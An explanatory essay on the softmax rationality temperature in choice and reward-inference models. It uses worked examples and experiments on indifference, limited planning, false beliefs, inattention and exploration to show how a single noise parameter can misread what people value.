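# The rationality temperature as a catch-all for distinct sources of human suboptimality

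## The temperature parameter and five reasons for choosing a worse option

The rationality temperature is a number in mathematical models of choice that sets how random a chooser is. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists use such models to infer what people value from what they choose, which computer scientists call reward inference. Robots that learn a task from human demonstrations depend on it. Language models do too, because developers train them partly on preference labels, which are people's recorded judgements of which of two model outputs is better.

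People do not always choose what they value most, which makes it harder to infer their values from their choices. A model that leaves no room for mistakes cannot explain someone who chooses A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. The usual solution is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and to use the temperature to represent how often they fail to. This treats all failures alike. A person may choose the worse option because they value the two about equally, had no time to think, had the facts wrong, were not paying attention, or wanted to find out what it was like. The same temperature can fit all five cases, even though they call for different conclusions about what the person wants.

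### The softmax rule

The standard model is the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It gives each option a a probability of

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where V(a) is the value of option a to the chooser and the sum runs over every option b on offer. The number β is the inverse temperature, and the temperature itself is 1/β. The name comes from physics, where the same formula describes how particles spread over states of different energy. With only two options the rule reduces to

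P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × value gap)),

where the value gap is V(A) − V(B). When β × gap is 0, the chooser takes A half the time. At 1 the figure is 73%, at 2 it is 88%, and at 4 it is 98%. Put another way, the logarithm of the odds of A over B equals β times the gap, which is how Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, reads β: as the chooser's sensitivity to differences in value.

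At β = 0 the values have no influence and every option is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the chooser always takes the best option, splitting evenly between any that tie for best. With three or more options, raising β always makes the best option more likely, but Helzner shows that the second-best option can also become more likely at first, at the expense of the worst, before it becomes less likely. So a person who picks the second-best option more often than last year may have become more careful.

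### Where the rule comes from

*Logit* (Train, 2012) traces the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a compact version of the argument. Suppose the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap in value between them. For three options A, B and C, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, while the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. A function that rises with the gap and turns sums into products must be an exponential, exp(β × gap), which gives the softmax.

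The argument depends on the third option, because with only two, any curve on which probability rises with the gap satisfies the assumption. Preference labels typically come from choices between two outputs, so the exact shape of the curve is a convention for such labels. Pitis also proposes the assumption as a standard for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce wanted to model people.

Another derivation starts from random utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) presents it for people who label language model outputs. Each annotator has a fixed utility for each response. At the moment of judgement, a random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) is added to each utility, and the annotator prefers the response with the higher total. The difference between two independent Gumbel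 draws follows a logistic curve, so the probability of preferring A is exactly the two-option formula above, with the temperature as the spread of the noise. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The choice of noise matters a little, since Gaussian noise gives a different model, Thurstone–Mosteller (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, 2025).

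The noise in this derivation covers whatever the analyst does not observe. That may include good reasons for the choice, so the noise is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a commuter takes the slow train on Fridays to sit with a friend. The choice looks like noise to an analyst who does not know about the friend.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule in a way that does tie β to error. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices yield, on average, the best available reward minus some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have that average. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, because any other would build in information the analyst does not have. The result is the softmax, in which the logarithm of each option's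 probability is a linear function of its reward, with slope β.

Each tolerated error ε therefore corresponds to one β. As ε approaches zero, β approaches infinity. When ε equals the average loss from picking at random, β is 0. Larger errors give a negative β, which describes someone who seeks out the worse options. If there are two options whose values differ by gap, a person who takes the worse one with probability q loses q × gap on average, so ε = q × gap and β = ln((gap − ε)/ε) / gap. With a gap of 1 and a tolerated error of 0.3, β is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

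Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, and that the derivation adds no other assumption about the person's choice. This holds for one fixed set of options. It does not carry over to the next set, because the theorem does not settle whether ε or β stays the same when the options change. Take the person above and shrink the gap from 1 to 0.5. If the tolerated error stays at 0.3, they must now take the worse option 60% of the time, which is absurd for somebody who is merely easy to satisfy. If β stays at 0.85, they take the better option 60% of the time and lose only 0.2. Nearly everybody who uses the rule keeps β fixed. That is a claim about how people respond when the stakes change, and evidence has to support it, since the entropy argument cannot. (Models in which information is costly also lead to a softmax-like rule.)

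### Why choices alone cannot fix β

The inverse temperature β and the value gap enter the formula only as a product. If a person takes A on 70% of occasions, the data show only that β × gap = 0.85. The person could care a great deal about A but choose erratically, with a gap of 10 and a β of 0.085, or barely care but choose very consistently, with a gap of 0.1 and a β of 8.5. More observations would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate the two factors. Pitis states the general result that multiplying all rewards by some factor and dividing β by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for competing players whose rewards and temperature are both unknown, and adds that a wrong guess at the temperature biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

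Most analysts fix the temperature instead of estimating it. Dong and colleagues set it to 1 for simplicity. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from EPFL's Transport and Mobility Laboratory, also sets the scale parameter to 1, and warns students that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing".

Setting β to 1 is harmless as long as β is constant. If one person takes A over B 70% of the time and A over C 84% of the time, the gap in value between A and C is about twice the gap between A and B, whatever the value of β. But β may differ between people or between occasions. If one person takes A 70% of the time and another 95%, an analyst who sets β to 1 for both will conclude that the second person's preference for A is about three and a half times as strong. The same data would arise if both preferred A equally and the second had a higher β, meaning they chose more consistently.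 An office that used this analysis to give the last portion to whoever wanted it more would then give it to the more consistent chooser.

Helzner fixes the scale differently, by giving the best possible outcome in a study a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Sensitivities can then be compared within that study, but not with another study whose best and worst outcomes are different. When outcomes are uncertain, the value of an option depends on both how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is and how much they would like it. A diner may avoid a restaurant because they dislike the food or because they expect to find no table, and either explanation can produce the same expected value. Helzner's simulations estimated the sensitivity precisely but largely failed to separate beliefs from utilities, because a change in one could offset a change in the other. Choices between lotteries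 with stated odds in principle pin down the utilities, because the chooser's private beliefs play no part in them. At the same total number of choices, however, they narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. More generally, it is impossible to separate a person's values from their irrationality using behaviour alone, without some assumption about one or the other.

### Five sources of apparently worse choices

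People who use the parameter β disagree about what it measures. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice for language models, in which β is one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, find that psychologists read it either as random noise in choosing or as a person's tendency to explore. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention another reading, in which β reflects the energy a person can spend on investigating the options. Each reading suits some situations, but none suits all five of those below.

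An indifferent person values the options equally, or nearly so, so there is no mistake to explain. When the gap in value is zero, β × gap is zero for every β, and the person's choices carry no information about how careful they are. Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomplete preference, in which a person neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry explains that dropping the axiom of completeness allows for incomplete preference. The softmax cannot represent it, because every option must have a value on a single scale.

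A person with limited computation has the relevant facts but has not worked out what follows from them, which can be sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires them to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Cundy and Filan give the more ordinary example of somebody crossing a city who chooses between walking and a taxi, because those have worked before, and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be fastest. It would be wrong to infer from this that they like taxis. Experimenters can also limit computation deliberately. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016), a study of 30 subjects, the fitted β rose by a roughly equal amount with each doubling of the time allowed per decision.

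A person with a false belief can reason well and still choose the worse option, because they take the option that would be best if the belief were true. When β is zero or more, the softmax picks the better of two options at least half the time, since randomness can only move choices towards even odds. A false belief, however, can lead someone to the worse option every time. An analyst who doesn't know about the belief will then conclude that the person prefers the worse option, even if the temperature is free to vary.

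Inattention is a failure to take in a visible fact. An inattentive person would state the fact correctly if asked, and would have nothing difficult to work out once they noticed it. The simplest model of inattention assumes that people lapse at a fixed rate, and that during a lapse they choose without regard to the values of the options. Inattention can overlap with other reasons for choosing a worse option. Someone who skips a notice because reading it is not worth the time is both inattentive and saving mental effort, and a notice they skipped last year may have left them with a false belief.

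Deliberate exploration is choosing an option that looks worse on present evidence in order to learn about it. The explorer gives that option an information bonus, which is extra value for what they would learn by trying it. The choice gives up some reward today but may well lead to more over a longer period, so it is an error only to an analyst who looks at one day at a time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration, and therefore adds a separate assumption that the learner's estimates approach the truth over time. The distinction matters in psychology, where Bolenz and colleagues review studies in which adolescents had a lower fitted β than adults. Adolescents may explore more, or their choices may simply be more random, and according to the review neither conventional models nor conventional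 tasks can distinguish the two.

### Five people and two canteens

Suppose an office has two canteens, A and B, and five employees each eat at A on 70% of days and at B on 30%. Each has a different reason.

| Person | Why A on 70% of days | Preference for A over B | What would take A to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower | Does not care, and goes with colleagues, who choose A on 70% of days | None | Colleagues who always choose A |
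| The occasional thinker | Works out that A is better on 40% of days; on the other 60% flips a coin, which comes up A half the time | Positive, of any size | Working it out every day |
| The misinformed employee | Wrongly believes that A is closed on 30% of days | Positive, of any size | A correct timetable |
| The inattentive employee | Fails to notice A on 30% of days | Positive, of any size | A sign that is hard to miss |
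| The explorer | Tries B three days in ten to learn about it | Positive on present evidence | Learning enough about B, if it is still worse |

The softmax fits all five perfectly, with β × gap = 0.85, because one adjustable number can always match one frequency. Changing the options tests the model. Suppose canteen A hires a better cook and the difference in quality between the canteens doubles. If β stays the same, the odds of choosing A are squared, from 7:3 to 49:9, and A's predicted share rises to 84%. A fourfold gap would give 97%.

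The follower's gap was zero, so doubling it changes nothing. He stays at 70% for as long as his colleagues do, and if they all move to A he goes to 100% without any change in his own tastes. The occasional thinker also stays at 70%, however good the food becomes, because she was already choosing A on the days when she works it out, and on the other days she flips a coin. Her share for A would rise only if she thought more often, which she might do if she heard about the new cook. If she worked it out on 69% of days, her share would reach 84% and the softmax prediction would be correct, but only because her thinking happened to increase by the right amount.

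Better food does not change the misinformed employee's choice on days when he believes the door is locked. With a correct timetable, he would choose A every day, under either the old cook or the new one. The timetable would not help the inattentive employee, who is not mistaken about the opening hours. She may respond to the new cook, but only if there is a visible sign of the improvement, such as a queue in the corridor.

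The explorer is the hardest to predict because her behaviour depends on what she does not yet know, and the formula has no term for that. She may keep visiting B three days in ten because it is as unfamiliar as before. She may stop visiting B next month because she has learnt enough, with no change in either canteen. Or the new cook may make A the less familiar of the two, so that curiosity as well as the food draws her to A.

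An analyst who keeps using the softmax after the change will misread most of these people. Suppose all five are still at 70%. If the analyst holds β fixed, they must conclude that the gap has not grown and that the new cook was worth nothing to any of the five. That is true of the follower but may be false of the others. If the analyst knows that the gap has doubled, they must conclude that β has halved, meaning that all five became more careless when the food improved. This is how misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of how people choose and how they really choose, affects reward inference. The model still fits the choices, but the inferred values or temperature are wrong.

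The same weakness appears when the menu changes. If the office opens a second counter with exactly the same food as B, Luce's assumption keeps the odds of A against each B counter at 7 to 3, so A's share falls from 70% to 54%. The misinformed employee would still go to A on every day he thought it was open. In Pitis's version for language models, a model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, and the softmax puts about 91% of the probability on the paraphrases.

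The difference would matter if a program ordered lunch for these people. If the program took 0.85 as the strength of a mild preference for A, it would switch an order to B whenever B was a little cheaper or quicker. The follower would not mind, as long as his colleagues' orders changed too. The misinformed employee might dislike B intensely and have eaten there only because he thought he had no alternative.

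## Indifference: the same choice offered several times

Someone who takes A one day and B the next may not mind which they get. Economists can test this by asking the same question several times in quick succession, so that new information or a change of mood is unlikely to explain a different answer. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) did this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* with 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

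### The repeated lottery questions

Each question offered two lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. In three of the ten questions, one lottery was indisputably better. For example, one paid 17 tokens on two faces and 18 on the other two, while the alternative paid 17 on all four. Three more questions were easy, such as a choice between a certain 85 tokens and a lottery that paid 96 on one face and 16 or less on the rest. The other four were hard. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

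In the first part of the experiment, each question came up four times, scattered among the others and without warning. On one of the four occasions, students could also pay one token (5 cents) to let a simulated coin choose the lottery. Later, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Only one of the 61 rounds, chosen at random, counted for payment, so students could not spread their risk by collecting winnings from several lotteries. They saw no results until the end, so they could not learn by trying a lottery out.

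| Questions | Switched, repeats far apart | Switched, repeats in a row | Paid for a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery better beyond dispute | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Any | 90% | 71% | 29% |

The figures are the shares of students who switched at least once. On any single hard question, between 33% and 48% of students switched when the repeats came in a row.

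The gap in average winnings between the two lotteries was a poor predictor of how many students would switch. The gap was half a token in the question about 17s and 18s, where 6% of students switched when the repeats were far apart. In one hard question it was 7.25 tokens, and 48% switched. Suppose an analyst treats the students as identical softmax choosers who care only about average winnings. Someone who takes the better lottery with probability p gives mixed answers to three repeats with probability 3p(1 − p). A switching rate of 6% then implies a p of 98% and a β of 7.7 per token, while a rate of 48% implies a p of 80% and a β of 0.19. The same students would have to be 40 times as sensitive to a token on the first question as on the second.

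A student who dislikes risk may find the two lotteries in a hard question closer in value than their average winnings suggest. Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each student's attitude to risk from a separate investment task. Whether a question was hard still predicted switching much better than the estimated gap in value between its lotteries did. But they had picked the hard questions because people in a pilot study split about evenly on them and answered slowly. In some of these questions, the two lotteries may be nearly equal in value under a utility function that nobody estimated.

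### Four readings of a changed answer

Students who are exactly indifferent have no reason to give the same answer twice, so indifference could explain switching. Agranov and Ortoleva reject this explanation because exact indifference should be rare, whereas switching was common. The coin flips are better evidence against it, because 24% of students paid a token for one on a hard question, which is a waste for anyone who does not mind which lottery they get. The 4% and 8% who paid on the other questions roughly indicate how many did so by accident.

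Error could also explain why people change their answers. In many models, a person with steady tastes gathers noisy evidence about the options until it strongly favours one. If the same question is repeated immediately, they have no reason to gather more, so their answer should not change. Response times fit that assumption. On hard questions, students took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each consecutive repeat, about as long as they needed to move the mouse. They were not working the problem out again, but many still changed their answer. Error or a shift in mood may still explain the 23% of students who switched only when the repeats were far apart. Agranov and Ortoleva also concede that tastes that fluctuate from second to second would fit their data.

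They favour a third explanation, deliberate randomisation, in which people switch because they want a mixture of the lotteries. Only one round counts, so choosing lottery A twice and B once gives a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Under expected utility theory, this mixture can never have a higher expected utility than the better lottery. If B is the worse one, mixing lowers expected utility by a third of the difference between them. The mixture can still appeal to someone who judges lotteries by several standards and wants to avoid doing badly on any of them.

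Randomising cost little in the main experiment, since giving up 7.25 tokens in one round out of 61 costs about 0.6 cents on average. Agranov and Ortoleva therefore have more convincing evidence from 26 Caltech students, who answered one hard question three times at ten times the stakes. Choosing the lottery with the lower average payoff once in the three times cost about 90 cents, and half of the students still switched.

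The students' explanations also suggest that they switched deliberately. Of 52 who had switched when the same choice was repeated in a row, 41 wrote that they did it on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, one reported being indifferent and none called it a mistake. However, the questionnaire asked for reasons afterwards, and a student who had clicked at random could easily have thought of one. The coders counted "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try" as deliberate, but a student who was indifferent or unable to compare the lotteries could also have written that. If people randomise because they use several standards, they should also break the rules of expected utility elsewhere. Students who broke them on a standard set of test questions were more likely to switch, but the correlation was only 0.22.

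Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the design with 109 students in Rome and a different set of lotteries. With repeats in a row, 27% of answers to hard questions and 20% of answers to easy questions differed from the student's first answer. The Californian students had hardly switched on easy questions. Switching was most common when a student chose a lottery that had the better chance of the top prize but was worse in some other respect. Manghi and colleagues conclude that the gap in average winnings does not matter, although in two of their regressions a larger gap goes with less switching.

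### What choice frequencies can show

The remaining explanation is that people switch because they cannot compare the options. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, use a third option to distinguish this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two options should treat them alike when comparing each with any third option.

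Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a job near their family and a job in the city, and picks each half the time. They also split evenly between the family job and a slightly worse-paid version of the city job, but they always choose the better-paid city job over the worse-paid one. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because if both city jobs were exactly as good as the family job, they would be exactly as good as each other. The pattern could easily arise, however, if the person cannot weigh family against money.

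No softmax fits this person either. If each comparison is offered equally often, the best-fitting softmax predicts that they choose the better-paid city job over the family job, and the family job over the worse-paid city job, 68% of the time each. The true figure for both is 50%. It also predicts that they choose the better-paid city job over the worse-paid one 82% of the time, when they always do. An analyst would infer a ranking with the family job in the middle, which the person never expressed.

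The test depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option, a serious limit that Ok and Tserenjigmid themselves point out. Someone who takes x over y 99% of the time can pass as indifferent between them, though a strict preference with an occasional slip is far more plausible. Softmax choices always pass, because at any finite β every option has some chance of being chosen. They are also compatible with what Ok and Tserenjigmid call experimentation, in which people mostly take their favourite and try lower-ranked options less often. The same frequencies could therefore come from someone with no preference or someone with a complete ranking. Passing the test is necessary for indifference but not sufficient. Ok and Tserenjigmid leave mistakes, changing tastes and deliberate randomisation out of their analysis.

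### The small-bonus test

The better-paid city job is the original job plus a small bonus, and economists also use such bonuses as a test. Suppose two people each split their choices 50/50 between two options they value equally, and an experimenter adds 0.1 units of value to one option. If the first person has a β of 20, β × gap rises from 0 to 2, and they choose the improved option 88% of the time. If the second has a β of 0.5, β × gap rises only to 0.05, and they choose it 51% of the time. The bonus therefore distinguishes two people whose original splits were identical. Because its size is known, it also provides a unit of value.

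The test works much better on careful people. About ten choices are enough to tell 88% from 50%, but telling 51% from 50% takes more than 6,000.

It can also mislead when a person can't compare the options. Suppose the city job scores 10 for pay and 2 for closeness to family, and the other job scores 2 and 10. The person thinks pay should get between 40% and 60% of the weight. At 40% the family job is ahead by 1.6, and at 60% the city job is ahead by 1.6. A bonus of 0.1 for the city job changes these leads to 1.5 and 1.7. Which job is ahead still depends on the weight, so the person may well keep splitting their choices evenly. Only a bonus of more than 1.6 would put the city job ahead under every weight they find reasonable. An analyst who assumes that the jobs are equal in value will infer from the lack of response that β is near zero and that the person is careless.

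Someone who wants a mixture may not respond to a small improvement in one job either. Suppose they judge every prospect by its worse score, and a coin flip between the jobs averages the scores. Each job alone is then worth 2 to them, and the coin flip is worth 6. If both of the city job's scores rise by 0.1, the best mixture is still exactly 50/50.

### People who turn down the bonus

Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, ran a small-bonus test with 100 people, all but one of them students. In one group, each person picked one of two dice, either of which gave an even chance of winning $10. In the other, each person picked one of two bags of red and blue balls and won if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They did not know the proportions, which the experimenters had drawn at random for each bag, so neither bag had an advantage. People in both groups could then have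 10 cents for switching to the other die or bag, and anyone who was indifferent should have taken it.

Many people in both groups refused to switch, more with the bags than with the dice. The economist Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences predicts refusals only with the bags. A person who does not know the odds may consider a range of them for each bag. Switching looks better under some and worse under others, and 10 cents is too little to make it look better under all of them.

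The refusals with the dice need a different explanation, probably regret. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to exchange one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed. More than 90% agreed to exchange a pen on the same terms. Someone who gives away a ticket may later see it win, which cannot happen with a pen. The pen exchanges also show that the payment was large enough to matter. In this kind of test it might not be, because indifference can be what Smith, in *The random thickness of indifference*, calls thick, meaning that a tiny gain does not break it. Sautua's bonus was 10 cents for both dice and bags, so its size cannot explain the difference between the groups. Sautua's earlier experiment, in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* (2016), found that regret and indecisiveness were equally important reasons for not switching.

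Studies have not settled how common incomplete preferences are. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a model of incomplete preferences, and simple mistakes could not explain the pattern. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney compared several explanations for why people choose mixtures, and attributed most cases to ordinary randomness in choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences or a taste for mixing.

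### What an even split reveals about values

The table shows how people who all split 50/50 between A and B would respond to a bonus of 0.1 on A. The last two rows use the scores from the job example.

| Reason for the 50/50 split | Takes A + 0.1 over B | Takes A + 0.1 over A | What the split reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, β = 20 | 88% | 88% | A and B have equal value |
| Indifferent, β = 0.5 | 51% | 51% | A and B have equal value |
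| Error so large that values have no influence (β = 0) | 50% | 50% | Nothing about either value |
| Cannot compare them | May stay at 50% | 100% | Neither ranks above the other, but they are not equal |
| Wants a mixture | 50% | 100% | The mixture is better than A or B alone |

The original split gives β × gap = 0 in every row. An analyst who has fixed β at 1 will conclude each time that A and B are equally good. A developer whose annotators had no opinion will conclude the same. An analyst who knows that A and B differ in value will conclude that β is zero and the person chooses at random.

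A single temperature still misdescribes the person who cannot compare A and B, even when the data include the bonus choices. Their choices between A + 0.1 and B suggest a β of zero, while their choices between A + 0.1 and A suggest an infinite one. An analyst who assumes A and B are equally good, and fits one β to equal numbers of the two kinds of choice, gets a β of about 11. That value describes a fairly careful person who takes the bonus 75% of the time in either comparison.

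These differences matter to anyone who chooses on the person's behalf. Always getting A is no loss to an indifferent person, but it gives someone who wanted the mixture an option they value at 2 instead of a coin flip they value at 6. If an assistant accepts the city job for the person with two job offers because their choices were evenly split, it decides for them how much their family matters.

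## Limited computation: planning in mazes and board games

A chess player who loses a queen by mistake still wants to win. Players know the aim of a board game and can see the whole position, so a bad move usually means that the player did not work out what would follow. Researchers can therefore use games to study limited computation while already knowing what the players want. Elsewhere, they have to infer people's values and computational limits together, which is much harder.

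### A simulated player for four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a larger relative of noughts and crosses. Two players take turns to place a piece on any free square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, far too many for anyone to search.

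The team built a simulated player with ten settings, which they adjusted until its moves resembled those of a particular person. It chooses a move in these steps:

1. With a fixed probability it lapses and plays on a random square.
2. Otherwise it begins by overlooking some of the patterns on the board. Each pattern, such as a particular row of three, has the same chance of dropping out, and it stays out until the move is over.
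3. It scores the position that each legal move would lead to. The score is a weighted sum of features: pieces near the centre, pairs, rows of three and rows of four. The player's own features count in favour and the opponent's count against. Random noise shifts every score a little.
4. It prunes, or discards, every move that scores more than a set amount below the best one.
5. It takes the most promising line of play so far and repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next move in that line, on the assumption that each side will do what is best for itself. Computer scientists call this best-first search.
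6. After each round it stops with a fixed probability. It then plays the move that has the highest score.

Suppose black can choose between a move that scores 2.3 and one that scores 1.8. Searching one step deeper reveals a reply by white that lowers the first move's score to 0.3. A player who stops searching before finding this reply will choose the first move, while one who continues will choose the second. Both want to win, and neither is choosing at random. Apart from noise, the first player will repeat the mistake whenever the position comes up. A softmax over the true values of the moves cannot reproduce this consistent mistake, just as it cannot reproduce the effect of a false belief.

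None of the ten settings controls the amount of noise. Doubling the noise would have the same effect as halving all the feature weights and the pruning threshold, so the team fixed the noise at 1. The same ambiguity exists between β and the value gap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, left out the temperature because of this ambiguity when they fitted similar models to language models' moves. One step of lookahead fitted those moves best.

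The simulated player predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it, in games that 40 people played against each other. Its predictions got worse when the team removed either the tree search or the tendency to miss patterns. Eye movements provide separate evidence for both the search and the missed patterns. Ten players tended to look at the squares that the simulated search visited. The team also examined positions in which only a missed pattern could explain the player's move. In most of these, the player had never looked at the square that the simulated player would have chosen if it hadn't missed the pattern.

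### What players gain from practice

In the learning experiment, 30 people played computer opponents in five sessions, held no more than two days apart. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, rose by 90 points. A player who improves that much should score about 63% against their former self.

To find out what had improved, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each session separately. They defined planning depth as the number of moves in the line of play that the simulated player finally judges best, averaged over several thousand positions. Depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and players missed fewer patterns. The team attributed 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer missed patterns, and a loss of 6.6 points to slightly worse feature weights. These figures add up to about 75, leaving about 15 points unaccounted for.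 The margins of error on the two gains, 11 and 12 points, are too wide to show which was larger.

An analyst who fitted a softmax to the true values of the moves would probably record all this as a rise in β. That would be correct, since the players did choose better moves more often. But a coach could not tell from the rise in β whether a pupil should practise looking ahead or checking the board for threats.

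Players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain their deeper planning. They may have learnt to take in the board more quickly, which would leave time to consider more positions. When people had to rebuild a board from memory, those who had played the five sessions were better than newcomers at reproducing the patterns that matter in the game. On one board, 84% of them reproduced a row of three correctly, compared with 42% of newcomers.

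A single temperature can also hide a change in how people plan. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, as expected if depth measures how much people compute, yet they played no better. According to the fitted model, they also missed patterns about 4 percentage points more often when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of the deeper search. An analyst who fitted only a temperature would have found little change in β and might have concluded that the extra time did not affect how people chose. However, it is odd that people would overlook more when they have more time, and the cancellation is inferred from fitted parameters, not observed directly.

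Practice also had effects outside the laboratory, among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a phone app. Between their first 20 games and their last 20, planning depth rose by a little under one move and they missed fewer patterns. Unlike the laboratory players, the app users also improved their feature weights, perhaps because theirs were worse to begin with. A beginner who gives a row of three too little weight has misjudged what leads to winning, but doesn't care any less about winning.

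### How much depends on the assumed search

Planning depth is inferred from a model of search, so a different model might give a different answer. For example, people may look for patterns that the model leaves out, and learning to value those patterns could be mistaken for planning further ahead. van Opheusden and colleagues reply that their fits separated depth from the weights of the patterns they had included. Stronger players also planned deeper under all 22 alternative versions of the model for which they could compute a depth. They concede that they cannot rule out patterns they did not think of.

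The effect of expertise on planning depth is more reliable than the depth estimates themselves. The model estimates a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. One reason is that the simulated player stops searching at random, so it often continues after its decision has settled. When the team added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimates fell. Researchers cannot infer from choices alone how soon a person stops in this way, but the effect of expertise held for a range of stopping thresholds.

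Complete beginners may hardly look ahead at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play each other at variants of noughts and crosses, nearly all of them new to the players, with one round of each game. A model that looks one step ahead and then applies a softmax accounted for most of the moves better than one that searches about five moves deep, and it was the best of three models in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also scored positions in a more elaborate way, so depth was not the only difference, and late in a game deeper versions did about as well. The successful model still contains a softmax, but applies it to the values the player estimates after looking one step ahead. A model can therefore include both a planning depth, which determines what the player thinks each move is worth, and a temperature,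 which determines how reliably they act on that estimate.

The four-in-a-row model treats some predictable behaviour as noise. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from the phone app. The best network typically assigned about 35% more probability than the planning model to the move a person made. Changing how the planning model weighs defence closed about a tenth of the gap.

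Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by watching people search. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, people looked for winning moves near the end of similar games and could try moves on a spare board before committing to one. They concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had opened up. This worked better than other shortcuts, but it made them miss their opponent's winning moves. Fitting a temperature would wrongly treat this systematic error as a general tendency to make mistakes.

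### The near prize and the distant prize

When the analyst does not know what a person wants, a mistaken model of planning leads to mistaken conclusions about the person's values. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the softmax probability of an option depends only on its true value, not on how hard that value is to find. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and takes the orange one when the route is easy to find. In a second maze, the best route to the orange star is at least as short as in the first but takes more search to find, and the person settles for blue. The softmax predicts the same behaviour in both mazes.

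In a numerical example, a person stands at a fork with a complete map but plans only two steps ahead. A prize of 1 lies two steps to the left and a prize of 10 lies five steps to the right, and they can have only one. They would much rather have the 10, but their planning never reaches it, so they go left 19 times out of 20 and wander right once.

Suppose the analyst knows what the prizes are worth. Going right is worth 9 more than going left, so at any β above zero the softmax predicts that the person will usually go right. Among non-negative values, the best fit is β = 0, which treats the choice as random and predicts going left only half the time. If the analyst allows negative values, the best fit is β = −0.33, which describes a person who seeks out the smaller prize.

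Suppose the analyst does not know what the distant prize is worth to this person and sets β to 1. Going left 19 times out of 20 then implies a gap of ln(19), or 2.9, in favour of the near prize. The analyst would conclude that the distant prize is worth 1 − 2.9 = −1.9, as if the person would give something up to avoid it. An assistant acting on this estimate would steer them away from the prize they want most. An assistant that knew about the two-step limit could tell them to turn right, which is the kind of hint Jacob and colleagues have in mind.

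Impatience is a more plausible alternative. If each step of distance multiplies a prize's value by 0.4, the near prize is worth 0.16 at the fork and the distant one 0.10, so an impatient person also goes left. Moving the prize of 10 closer while keeping the prize of 1 two steps away distinguishes the explanations.

| Explanation | 10 is five steps away | 10 is three steps away | 10 is two steps away |
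|---|---|---|---|
| Plans two steps ahead | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 | Takes the 10 |
| Is impatient | Takes the 1 | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 |
| Dislikes the larger prize | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
| Chooses at random (β = 0) | Takes either | Takes either | Takes either |

The two-step planner's choice reveals which prize they prefer only when both are within two steps. Their other choices reveal how far they plan.

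### Inferring how long someone searched

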